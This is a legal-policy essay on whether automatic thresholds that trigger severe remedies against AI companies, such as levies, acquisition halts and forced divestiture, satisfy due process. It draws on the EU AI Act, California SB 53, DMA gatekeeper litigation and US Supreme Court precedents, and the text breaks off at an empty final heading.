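# Due-process limits on imposing severe economic remedies automatically

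## Automatic triggers and the ladder of remedies

Due process is the principle that a government must follow fair procedures when it takes away someone's liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution applies this principle to the federal government and the Fourteenth applies it to the states, and both protect companies as well as people. Due process usually requires notice of what the government intends and a chance to respond. That chance is worth little if the law leaves nothing to dispute, and some laws come close to this by imposing a stated consequence once a measured quantity reaches a stated level. Such a rule is an automatic trigger, and the measured quantity is its indicator.

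Automatic triggers are common, and most of them are mild. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives some examples. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets come under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union face greater scrutiny, whether or not anyone has accused them of wrongdoing. Some proposals for artificial intelligence companies would use automatic triggers to impose much more severe remedies. They would measure a company's power and attach a remedy to each level, from disclosure up to divestiture, which is a legal requirement to sell or separate part of the business. Together these form a ladder, and each level with its remedy is a rung. The legal difficulty grows with the severity of the remedy, because almost everyone would expect a hearing before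 losing half a company, while hardly anyone expects one before having to file a form.

### Measuring power

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Concentration becomes extreme when AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, and the new order then becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. For example, a company could control models or computing on which governments and whole industries depend, and then dictate terms to them. A leader might also use obedient AI systems to replace the executives, officials or soldiers who could have refused orders.

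Most of what a regulator can count relates only to the first step, acquiring power, and even there the choice of what to count matters a good deal. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Nvidia took 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Computing capacity looks less concentrated when it is measured by who uses it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together probably use less than half of the world total, though their share may become much larger within a few years. The cloud companies would therefore top a list based on ownership, but some of the labs would move up if the list were based on use.

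A composite score tries to capture several kinds of power at once. The AI Power Disparity Index, which a group of academics proposed in 2025, is the most developed design. It starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea that power is a relation between two parties, and for each pair of actors it would record:

- the resources that one party can draw on, such as data or money;
- the means it has of using them;
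- which parts of the other party's behaviour it can affect, and by how much;
- what it costs one side to exert the influence and the other side to refuse.

Experts from universities, industry, government and civil society would choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys, a technique called the Delphi method. The 2025 proposal was a framework with no values filled in. Its designers hoped that policymakers would use the index somewhat as US antitrust agencies use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squared market shares of the firms in a market. But they thought it futile to seek a single number for a company's total power over others, since the dimensions may have no common unit. A law that required one score per company would have to combine the dimensions despite that objection.

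Training compute, by contrast, is a very simple measure. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The methods for counting it are fairly settled, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, if only to draw up a budget. However, it measures an input to one model. Legislators have used it as a rough sign of what the model can do, but it does not measure how much power the developer holds.

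### The thresholds already in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, but the threshold remains in the consolidated text of 27 July, in the European Commission's *Article 51*. A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must then evaluate the model (which includes attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware against theft and misuse.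 The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in its client note *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to any developer that trains or starts to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

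The second number is revenue. A developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its own models internally. These duties apply automatically to larger developers, but the state can collect a civil penalty from them, of up to $1 million per violation, only through a lawsuit brought by its Attorney General.

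Neither law makes its threshold a trigger for a levy, a halt on acquisitions or a forced sale. This matches most of the advice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute to identify models for notification and closer study, and using the results to inform any further measures. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute may work best as an easily applied first filter.

### An invented statute

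To test the heavier remedies, suppose a legislature passed a law that gives each large AI company a score from 0 to 100, combining several indicators of concentrated power. The score alone determines which remedies apply. The law and its numbers are hypothetical.

| Score | Remedy | What the company must do or accept |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Disclosure | Publish information about its models, computing and ownership |
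| 50 | Outside inspection | Let independent inspectors examine its models and records |
| 60 | Levy | Pay the state a fixed share of its revenue |
| 70 | Temporary halt | Stop acquiring other companies, or stop training and releasing models |
| 80 | Access duty | Give rivals access to its computing, models or data |
| 90 | Divestiture | Sell or separate part of the business |

The remedies accumulate, so a company with a score of 85 is subject to the first five. The invented statute provides no hearing before any of them takes effect and leaves the courts little or no room to intervene afterwards.

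A composite score depends heavily on how its components are weighted, so whoever sets the weights decides a large part of every future case. For example, a company might rate 90 out of 100 for its share of computing, 80 for its share of the market and 40 for how far public bodies depend on it. With equal weights, it scores 70, which triggers a halt. If computing counts for 60%, market share for 30% and public dependence for 10%, the same company scores 82 and must open its systems to rivals. If the weights are instead 20%, 30% and 50%, it scores 62 and only pays the levy.

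### What "automatic" can mean

A legislature could write any of these rungs in at least three ways, and the choice heavily affects a company's legal position. One example is the rung at 70, in the version that halts acquisitions.

The statute might provide that a company whose score reaches 70 shall not acquire another company for twelve months. This duty is self-executing, meaning that it binds the company as soon as its score reaches 70, without any official decision. The company calculates its own score, as developers in California count their own operations, and then either drops its deal or breaks the law. A court considers the matter only if somebody sues. A company that thinks its true score is 69 must either obey a rule that may not apply to it or risk a penalty.

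Or the statute might require the regulator to order a twelve-month halt within 30 days of finding that a company has reached a score of 70. Lawyers would call that a mandatory action, a measure that an official must take after finding that the level has been reached. The regulator cannot spare a company because the planned deal is harmless or the timing is bad. But there is now a dated, signed official finding, which the company can challenge only by disputing the score.

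Under a rebuttable presumption, the law would presume from the score, for example, that a company at 70 holds dangerous power, and the regulator would order the halt unless the company proved otherwise. The company could accept the score as accurate and still win, perhaps by showing that its customers can leave whenever they like. The score would place the burden of proof on the company without settling whether its power is dangerous.

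Real laws mix these forms. California's duties are self-executing, as is the European duty to notify the Commission, but classification as a systemic risk in Europe rests on a presumption.

The self-executing form may be the easiest to evade, even though it sounds the harshest. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies judged for themselves whether they were covered, and widespread "null compliance" followed. The form also suits some remedies badly. A company can stop buying rivals without instructions, but it can hardly carry out a divestiture until somebody has decided which part to sell and by what date, and an access duty needs a price. For remedies at the top of the ladder, an official will therefore probably have decisions to make however the legislature words the trigger, unless the statute itself specifies every detail.

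### Why anyone wants this, and why others fear it

One argument for automatic triggers is that they can act faster than a conventional antitrust suit, which takes years against a large company. If Stead and Hobbs are right that extreme concentration can become self-reinforcing and irreversible, a careful judgment might come too late for anyone to enforce. A company that controls systems on which a government depends is also well placed to press that government for leniency, so there is a case for setting the consequences early, while no company is strong enough to bargain over them. Automatic triggers also help companies, because a developer that can work out its position before a training run can prepare for the consequences or stay below the threshold.

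But the number behind an automatic trigger may be wrong. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that the industry use pre-training loss, a measure of how well a basic language model compresses text, as a shared speed limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December with figures reported by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902, where lower means better compression), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's internal capability index, 149 to 137, so a limit based on loss would have caught the weaker model first.

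Kaplan also warned that developers would find ways to manipulate the number. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim at it. Composite scores have the same weakness. The designers of the AI Power Disparity Index mention counting press releases as one possible sign of political influence, and a company facing a levy could easily issue fewer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the EU threshold leaves out the computing a model uses after training, so developers can also shift work to that stage.

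A fixed threshold can also become outdated, and it can be over-inclusive and under-inclusive at the same time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, a large number for a rule aimed at the most advanced few. Epoch AI concluded more generally that regulators must either handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. If so, most of them fall below California's threshold, and releasing one does not by itself require a transparency report.

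Such mistakes are tolerable for a disclosure rule, because a company files an unnecessary report or the public misses one it should have had. At 90 on the hypothetical ladder, the same mistake would mean breaking up the wrong company.

### The legal ideas involved

Due process applies only to a deprivation, meaning a government act that takes away a protected interest in property or liberty. A levy on revenue clearly qualifies, but a duty to publish some figures may not. A prior hearing gives the company notice and a chance to answer, in writing or in person, before the measure takes effect. A later hearing gives it that chance only afterwards, when a blocked merger may have collapsed or a division may have been sold. Judicial review is a separate safeguard in which a court examines whether an official act was lawful. A company might get a hearing from the regulator but no access to a court,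 or the reverse.

US law does not generally require a legislature to hear each affected company before it passes a general rule, but an official who decides one company's case usually must give that company a hearing. An automatic trigger resembles both situations, because its wording is general but only a handful of companies in the world might ever reach 70. If the legislature writes the rule so narrowly that everyone knows which company it is aimed at, that company may call it a bill of attainder, a statute that punishes named or easily identified persons without a trial. The Constitution forbids such statutes.

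Someone also has to choose the weights and revise the levels as the technology changes. The nondelegation rule bars a legislature from giving others its lawmaking power without a guiding standard. The rule matters most for a score whose formula an agency or expert panel can rewrite.

Two other legal doctrines, takings and proportionality, concern the remedy itself and would apply even if the procedure were perfect. Under takings law, the government owes compensation when it appropriates property or regulates it so heavily that the regulation counts as a taking. That would not necessarily prevent a forced sale, but it could make one expensive. Proportionality requires a measure to suit a legitimate aim, go no further than needed and not do more harm than good. Courts in the European Union and Germany apply this test widely, as does the European Court of Human Rights, while US courts have no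 equally general test for economic regulation. A fixed ladder of remedies is harder to justify under proportionality because the legislature weighs the harms and benefits once, in advance, for companies whose circumstances it cannot yet know.

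## What a company can dispute once the law fixes a number

Suppose the invented statute is in force and a company learns that it has scored 91, one point above the level for divestiture. It would like to explain that it has treated its customers fairly, that rivals are catching up and that a forced sale would break up a useful research team. A government lawyer has an argument for not listening:

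1. When government makes a general rule, it owes no individual hearing to the people whom the rule affects.
2. When an official applies the rule, a person may demand a hearing only on the facts that the rule makes relevant.
3. Under this rule the only relevant fact is the score.

If all three are true, the company may dispute only whether the score was right. This is a strong argument in US law. Supreme Court decisions support the first two steps, and a legislature can make the third true by drafting the statute carefully. But the people who lost those cases usually had some protection that the invented statute leaves out.

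### General rules and individual decisions

The line between making a rule and deciding a case comes from two property-tax disputes in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Structure of Administrative Law*, the city had paved a street and charged the adjoining landowners for it. The owners could send in written objections, but the city council confirmed the charges without letting anyone speak. The Supreme Court held that an owner must have the chance to support an objection with argument, however brief, and if necessary with evidence, however informal.

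A few years later Colorado's tax authorities raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 per cent, again without hearing the owners. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the increase in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to "more than a few people", it is impracticable to give each of them a direct voice in making it, and that their protection lies in their political power over the people who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* as a case in which the city had charged a small number of owners, each on individual grounds.

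An owner in *Londoner* might have known that the new paving benefited one lot less than the lot next door, but an owner in *Bi-Metallic* had no comparable evidence to offer, since everybody's valuation rose by the same proportion. The Court applied similar reasoning to Congress in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985), where a statute had reduced food-stamp benefits for a large class of households. The Court held that the legislative process had given those households all the process they were due on whether to make the cut.

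An AI ladder fits this pattern less well, because perhaps three companies in the world would come near its upper rungs, and three is "a few" on any reading. But courts have given more weight to the grounds of a decision than to the number of companies it affects. In *Anaconda v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court considered a proposed limit on sulphur emissions in one Montana county where Anaconda was the only significant source. The court refused the company a trial-type hearing because the limit was still a general policy decision in which many other people had an interest. Holmes's political safeguard also works rather well for companies of this size, which have few votes but can get a meeting with a legislator much more easily than a Denver landlord could.

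A class of three companies can count as general, provided the legislature sets the level in advance, for reasons that would apply to any company, and leaves the class open to newcomers. The case for calling it general is weaker if the law covers "any company that scored above 90 last June", since no company can now enter or leave that group. It is weaker still if an agency adjusts the weights while looking at three companies' files and knows which of them each adjustment will catch. The agency is then deciding individual cases, much as Denver's council did in *Londoner*, and that case becomes the better precedent.

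### Only the facts that matter

Three Supreme Court decisions support the second step, and they differ in ways that matter for a forced sale.

*United States v. Storer Broadcasting* (1956) concerned a Federal Communications Commission rule that limited each owner to five television stations. Storer already had five and had applied for another in Miami. The Commission dismissed the application on the day it adopted the limit, although the governing statute entitled applicants to a full hearing before a refusal. The Court held that the Commission did not need to give a hearing on an application that broke the limit on its face, since nothing Storer could prove would have changed the answer. But the Court relied on the fact that Storer could have asked for a waiver and given reasons why the limit should not apply to it.

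The closest analogue to a composite score is the grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), which the US Social Security system used to decide many disability claims. An official determined the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience, and the matching cell in the grid gave the result, disabled or not disabled. Carmen Campbell argued that the government had to identify particular jobs that she could do. The Court held that the agency could settle by rule, once for all claimants, whether suitable jobs exist in the national economy, because that is a general question. Claimants still had a hearing on their own four factors, and they could also show that the grid did not fit their circumstances.

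Both of those cases were about what a statute required. On the constitutional question, the government's best authority is *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003). Connecticut published the names, addresses and photographs of convicted sex offenders, and one of them argued that due process entitled him to a hearing on whether he was currently dangerous. The Court saw no reason to hold one, because the statute made publication depend on the conviction alone and his current dangerousness was irrelevant under it.

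Under *Doe*, a company that scores 91 would probably lose if it offered to prove that it is harmless, because the statute orders a sale at 90 whether or not the company is harmless. But the one fact that counted against Doe, his conviction, came from criminal proceedings in which he had every opportunity to contest the charge, whereas the company's score comes from an office. *Doe* lets a legislature decide which fact matters, but it gives little support for accepting that fact without letting the company contest it.

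The legislature also can't refuse a hearing on a fact that its own law makes relevant. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up security for the damages claimed, and it refused to consider who had been at fault. Because the same scheme spared drivers whom a court had already cleared of liability, fault was relevant, and the Supreme Court required a hearing on it before the suspension. The same reasoning would apply to a ladder with humane exceptions. If the rung at 90 does not apply where a sale "would endanger essential services", the company can demand a hearing on whether the sale would do so.

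An older and more fundamental objection comes from *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973), which struck down a Connecticut rule that permanently classified certain university students as non-residents and charged them higher fees, however good their evidence that they had since settled in the state. The state had presumed a fact that was often untrue and forbidden anyone to disprove it. A company could say the same about a law that treats a score of 90 as conclusive proof of dangerous power. Two years later, though, *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975) upheld a rule that denied survivors' benefits to anyone who had married the deceased less than nine months before the death. Congress wanted to exclude sham marriages, and it could use a fixed period to avoid the expense of examining each marriage. Since then the *Vlandis* argument has rarely worked against economic rules. It may still have some force here, because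 the *Salfi* Court stressed that the claimants were asking for public money, whereas a divestiture takes away something the company already owns. A careful legislature would avoid the issue by ordering the sale at a score of 90 without saying what the score proves.

### Getting the score right

Once the law fixes a number, a company can dispute only whether the regulator applied it accurately. The company can argue that the regulator counted an affiliate the company does not control, used last year's data, applied an old version of the formula or made an arithmetic error. It cannot argue that the formula gives too much weight to computing, since that is a complaint about the rule.

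A legislature might try to make accuracy irrelevant too, by basing the sale on the published score whether or not it is correct. This would require a very broad reading of *Doe*, and a federal court in Texas was unreceptive to a similar approach.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district rated teachers partly by a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and a low rating could end a teacher's career. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its formula and code as trade secrets. Teachers received their scores with some general explanation but could not reproduce them, and the district did not check them. Mistakes could have come from anything from a typing error to a fault in the code. They were also difficult to correct because the scores depended on one another, so a change to one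 teacher's data would have required rerunning the analysis for the whole district and could have changed every other teacher's score.

The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural due-process claim because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He reasoned that when a public body makes serious decisions with a secret formula, the remedy is to overturn the policy, so SAS could keep its formula secret. He rejected the teachers' separate claim that the method was too irrational to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use quite crude measures. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify. The ruling's reasoning applies directly to a composite score with a confidential formula, which the government could use even if it were crude, provided that whoever is scored can check the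 result. But a ruling by one trial court at that stage binds no other court.

Michigan's experience shows how often unchecked automated findings can be wrong. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and sent claimants a short questionnaire when the two did not match. Some mismatches arose because the system spread a worker's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, so someone who had lost a job halfway through seemed to have been earning while claiming. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer opened. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud, and the penalty could reach four times the benefits paid, plus interest. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement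 and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong.

The courts took years to provide a remedy. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the time limit for suing ran from the day the state took a claimant's money, which saved some of the claims. In 2022 it held by four votes to three that claimants could seek damages for violations of the state constitution's due-process clause. The case later settled for $20 million. The claimants formally had notice and a chance to answer, but the process failed because the notice often reached nobody and no person examined the calculation.

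### A company two points below the line

A score can be wrong even if everybody is careful. Suppose that a company's true score is 88, the threshold for divestiture is 90, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. An upward error of at least 2 points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, would occur in about 25 per cent of measurements. In those cases, the company would be ordered to sell part of its business when it should not be.

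The table compares several ways a regulator could respond, both for this company and for a second company, with a true score of 92, that the law should catch.

| Rule | Company at 88 wrongly caught | Company at 92 wrongly missed |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of 90 or more | 25% | 25% |
| Average of four independent readings is 90 or more | 9% | 9% |
| One reading of 95 or more | 1% | 84% |
| Any one of four independent readings is 90 or more | 69% | 0.4% |
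| Average of four readings that share half their error is 90 or more | 20% | 20% |

Averaging several readings reduces both kinds of mistake because independent errors partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the average is that of a single reading divided by the square root of the number of readings, so four readings cut it from 3 points to 1.5, and nine cut it to 1. A five-point safety margin protects the company at 88 almost completely, but it lets most companies at 92 escape. A legislature might accept that trade-off for a forced sale but not for a disclosure duty.

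The statute in the fourth row measures companies every quarter and acts on the first reading above 90. This creates four opportunities a year to act against the wrong company by chance, even though quarterly measurement looks cautious.

Averaging also helps much less if the readings share a source of error. Four inspectors who all rely on the same market survey will all repeat its mistakes. If half of the variance in each reading comes from a shared source (a correlation of 0.5), the average of four readings would still put a company with a true figure of 88 over the threshold one time in five, and the average of a thousand would do so about 17 per cent of the time. A constant bias is worse, because averaging makes the regulator more certain of a wrong number. If the regulator always counts some leased chips twice and so adds three points to every reading, a single reading would put the same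 company over the threshold 63 per cent of the time, and an average of nine would do so 84 per cent of the time.

A hearing is useful for errors of this second type. Repeated measurement won't reveal that the chips belong to somebody else, but the company can say so and produce the lease. Courts also consider the risk of error when deciding whether a hearing must come before the sanction.

### Arguing with the number in Europe

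The EU's legislators have avoided the harshest version of the government lawyer's argument by making some thresholds rebuttable. A developer that claims an exception under Article 52 of the AI Act must offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

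The courts have given much more guidance on a similar clause in the Digital Markets Act, or DMA, which imposes special duties on the largest online platforms. The Act calls these companies gatekeepers. Article 3 describes a gatekeeper in words and then presumes that a company fits the description if it meets three sets of numbers:

- for a significant impact on the EU market, annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, with the same service in at least three member states;
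- for an important gateway between businesses and their customers, at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU;
- for an entrenched position, those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company over the thresholds may still argue under Article 3(5) that "exceptionally" it is not a gatekeeper. The Commission can reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumptions into question. If the arguments do, it may open a market investigation.

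ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried this route, which led to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024). TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, and the company did not dispute before the court that it met the thresholds. It argued that they gave a misleading picture because its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, its market value came mainly from China, and its users also used other social networks.

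The judges accepted that a company may use non-numerical evidence, as long as it relates directly to one of the presumptions. They pointed out that nobody could rebut the presumption of an entrenched position if the only evidence allowed were the number of years above the threshold. They did not allow arguments about how to define the market or about the efficiency of the company's conduct, which the legislature had excluded. They also set a high standard of proof, requiring the company to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question, rather than just raise doubts.

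ByteDance did not meet that standard. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the judges thought the Commission had been wrong to call the company's low EU turnover irrelevant, but they found that ByteDance had not proved that anything stopped it from using its Chinese wealth in Europe. They also found that the Commission had never told ByteDance that it thought the company had an ecosystem of linked services, but this did not change the outcome because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient. The process took just over two months. ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, received its preliminary views on 26 July, replied on 2 August and became a gatekeeper on 5 September.

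ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which heard the case in May 2026. On 15 October its adviser, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, recommended dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the high standard but restated it as requiring "genuinely compelling" arguments with no easily identifiable weaknesses. Biondi also thought that the Commission must open an investigation if a company meets the standard, although the Act says only that it "may". In his view, all the rebuttal evidence must arrive with the notification. Schrepel objects that this reverses ordinary EU competition law, where the authority carries the burden of proof and a company can still bring new evidence to court. The Straits Times reported in *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* that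 the judges would probably rule in the following months and that they follow such opinions in about four out of five cases.

Rebuttals sometimes succeed. The Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser without an investigation. It investigated Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising services and Apple's iMessage and designated none of them, although the browser company Opera is challenging the Microsoft decision. A company can therefore avoid designation even if it meets the numerical threshold, but it must submit its arguments and evidence when it reports having done so.

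A company may have to comply with a remedy long before a court annuls it. In June 2026 the General Court upheld Meta's gatekeeper status for Messenger but annulled it for Facebook Marketplace because the Commission had not given sufficient reasons, according to Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation*. The Commission had already ended the Marketplace status in April 2025, after changes by Meta left the service below the threshold of 10,000 business users. But Meta had to comply from March 2024, as the General Court of the European Union's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026) records. A company can stop following conduct rules once a court annuls them, but if the remedy had been divestiture, Marketplace might have belonged to someone else for two years by the time of the judgment.

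### Which numbers anyone can check

All of this assumes that the company and a court can find out whether the number is right, and that depends heavily on the type of number.

Companies and regulators can disagree widely about even a raw quantity such as a count of users. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users for online platforms, but the Commission has never laid down a method for counting them. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the case of Stripchat, a pornography site. Its operator, Technius, reported about 31 million users after subtracting 49 per cent of its visitors on the ground that they left after one page. The Commission rejected that subtraction, arrived at about 62 million and designated the site. In August 2024 Technius recalculated and got about 37 million, still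 below the threshold. The General Court ruled in October 2026 that this figure came too late, because the lawfulness of the decision depended on the data available when the Commission made it. The judges also thought that ten working days had been long enough for Technius to respond and that the lack of an official method was not unlawful.

The online shop Zalando had a similar dispute, arguing that only about 30 million people counted as users of the part of its site where outside sellers trade. Euronews (2025) reported that the General Court let the Commission use a figure of more than 83 million because all of the site's visitors could have seen those sellers' offers. In both cases the uncertainty worked against the company. That may be fair when the company holds the data and the consequence is a set of safety duties, but it would be harsh when the consequence is having to sell a division.

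Training compute should be easier to verify than user numbers, because it leaves records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud providers already log the type of chip, the hours used and the power drawn, mostly for billing. An auditor could use these logs to make a reasonable estimate of training compute, at least for training on rented machines. But Ansari finds that existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Chips with tamper-proof counters for their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and then about four more years to spread widely.

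The harder disputes are about what to count. Pistillo and Villalobos describe distillation, in which a developer trains a new model partly on the outputs of an older one. They recommend that regulators account for a reduction in compute of up to about ten times. When they wrote, the AI Act did not make clear whether the older model's training should count if that model was below the threshold. A court can settle such a question by interpreting the statute, which leaves only arithmetic that both sides can repeat.

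A company usually knows its own sales but not the market total needed to calculate its share, which depends on its rivals' confidential sales and on a judgment about who those rivals are. Suppose that a chip company sells 45 of the 50 units on the open market and that the big cloud companies make another 50 for their own use. Its share is 90 per cent if those chips do not count and 45 per cent if they do. Competition authorities and courts have long settled this problem with economic evidence, but the process is slow, and one attraction of a fixed number was avoiding it. The DMA's drafters evidently saw this, since they used absolute thresholds and excluded arguments about market definition.

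A composite score has all these difficulties and others. If part of it comes from a survey of experts, there may be no record to check their answers against. If it ranks companies against each other, correcting one company's score changes the rest, as in Houston. It is also unclear what a "true score" of 88 would mean, because a power score, unlike a company's training compute, has no true value apart from its formula. A hearing can therefore establish at most that the regulator used the right figures and followed the published steps. To check this, the company needs the formula, the weights and the data, including the data about its rivals.

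A legislature could avoid part of this problem by not combining the indicators. The DMA requires a company to meet each threshold separately, so a dispute over business users concerns a single count. Meta could end the Marketplace designation by showing that this count had fallen too low. Under the invented statute, the same correction might change the total by only a point or two and leave the company above 90.

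## Whether the hearing must come before the sanction

A company that can dispute only its score still needs to do so before the sanction takes effect. If the regulator has counted someone else's chips, a hearing held after a forced sale can establish the mistake but can't prevent the sale. US courts do not always require a hearing first. They use a balancing test that the Supreme Court devised in a case about disability benefits and has since applied to the suspension of driving and horse-training licences and the seizure of a house in Hawaii.

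### The three factors

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He wrote back that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back as the agency thought. The agency stopped his payments anyway, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a full hearing first.

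The Supreme Court ruled against him. Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that courts should weigh three factors:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and how much additional procedure would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the additional procedure.

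Eldridge's private interest was limited to the use of the money while he waited for a hearing, because he would receive full back pay if he won. Powell conceded that the wait could last more than a year. But the benefits were not based on financial need, unlike the welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the only case in which the Court had required something close to a trial before a cutoff. Justice Brennan dissented, noting that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed.

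On the risk of error, Powell thought medical reports would settle most cases and claimants could answer them in writing. The parties put the success rate of appeals anywhere from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on what they counted. Powell gave these figures limited weight because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. Almost everyone would ask for a hearing if asking kept the payments coming, so the government had an interest in avoiding the cost of more hearings and of paying ineligible people while they waited.

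The decision gives less support to the invented statute than the result suggests. Before Eldridge lost anything, he had received the agency's reasons, could see his file and had replied in writing. Powell also restated the rule that some form of hearing must come before the government *finally* deprives a person of property. He explained that a claim to an earlier hearing rests on the idea that a later one cannot give full relief. Whether a hearing must come before the sanction at each rung of an AI ladder therefore depends heavily on what a company would get back if it won afterwards.

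### A driver's record and a company's score

The most useful precedent for defenders of automatic triggers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dixon v. Love* (1977), because Illinois used penalties that increased in steps. Its Secretary of State assigned points to each traffic offence according to its severity. After three convictions in twelve months, a driver with 20 to 44 points faced suspension for up to two months, one with 75 to 89 faced up to six months, and one with more than 110 lost the licence for at least a year. A further rule required revocation for anyone suspended three times within ten years. Drivers could get a full hearing only after the sanction took effect.

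Love, a truck driver, had already had his licence suspended twice when he was charged with three speeding offences. The state warned him by letter that he would lose his licence if convicted a third time, and a court convicted him four days later. In June 1975 he received three days' notice of the revocation.

No justice dissented from upholding it. The Court accepted that Illinois could not give a driver back the lost months, which made Love worse off than Eldridge in that respect. But a licence was less vital than subsistence income, and the state offered restricted permits for commercial driving and hardship. The risk of error was small because revocation was "largely automatic". Drivers could write in to correct a clerical mistake, and Love, who did not dispute his convictions, could have used a hearing only to ask for leniency. The state also had a strong interest in road safety, and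 drivers would routinely demand hearings if that postponed the sanction. The Court even thought the system fairer than individual hearings, because under clear rules drivers knew what to expect and similar drivers were treated alike.

However, only the step from the convictions to the revocation was automatic. Love could have had a full court hearing before each conviction was counted, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on those opportunities when it found the risk of error low. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Marshall, stressed that the ruling covered only a mandatory revocation after three suspensions and did not let an official revoke a licence on a private judgment that someone's record showed disrespect for the law.

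An AI power score usually has no comparable process behind it. Developers report their own training compute, analysts estimate market shares, and a panel of experts may judge how far public bodies depend on a company. The company may never have had a chance to contest any of these figures. Multiplying a 90 by 60 per cent is as reliable as counting three suspensions, but the result will be wrong if the 90 is wrong. A few possible components would already have been contested, such as a court's finding after a trial that a company holds an illegal monopoly. The regulator can count that finding much as Illinois counted convictions.

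A legislature could add the missing hearings by requiring the regulator to send each company its component figures every year, hear any objections and then finalize the figures. If the total later reached 90, the company would already have had a chance to contest everything that mattered, and *Dixon* would be strong authority for imposing the sanction immediately. With only a few companies near the upper rungs, the burden on the regulator would be small.

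### Acting first on a reliable report

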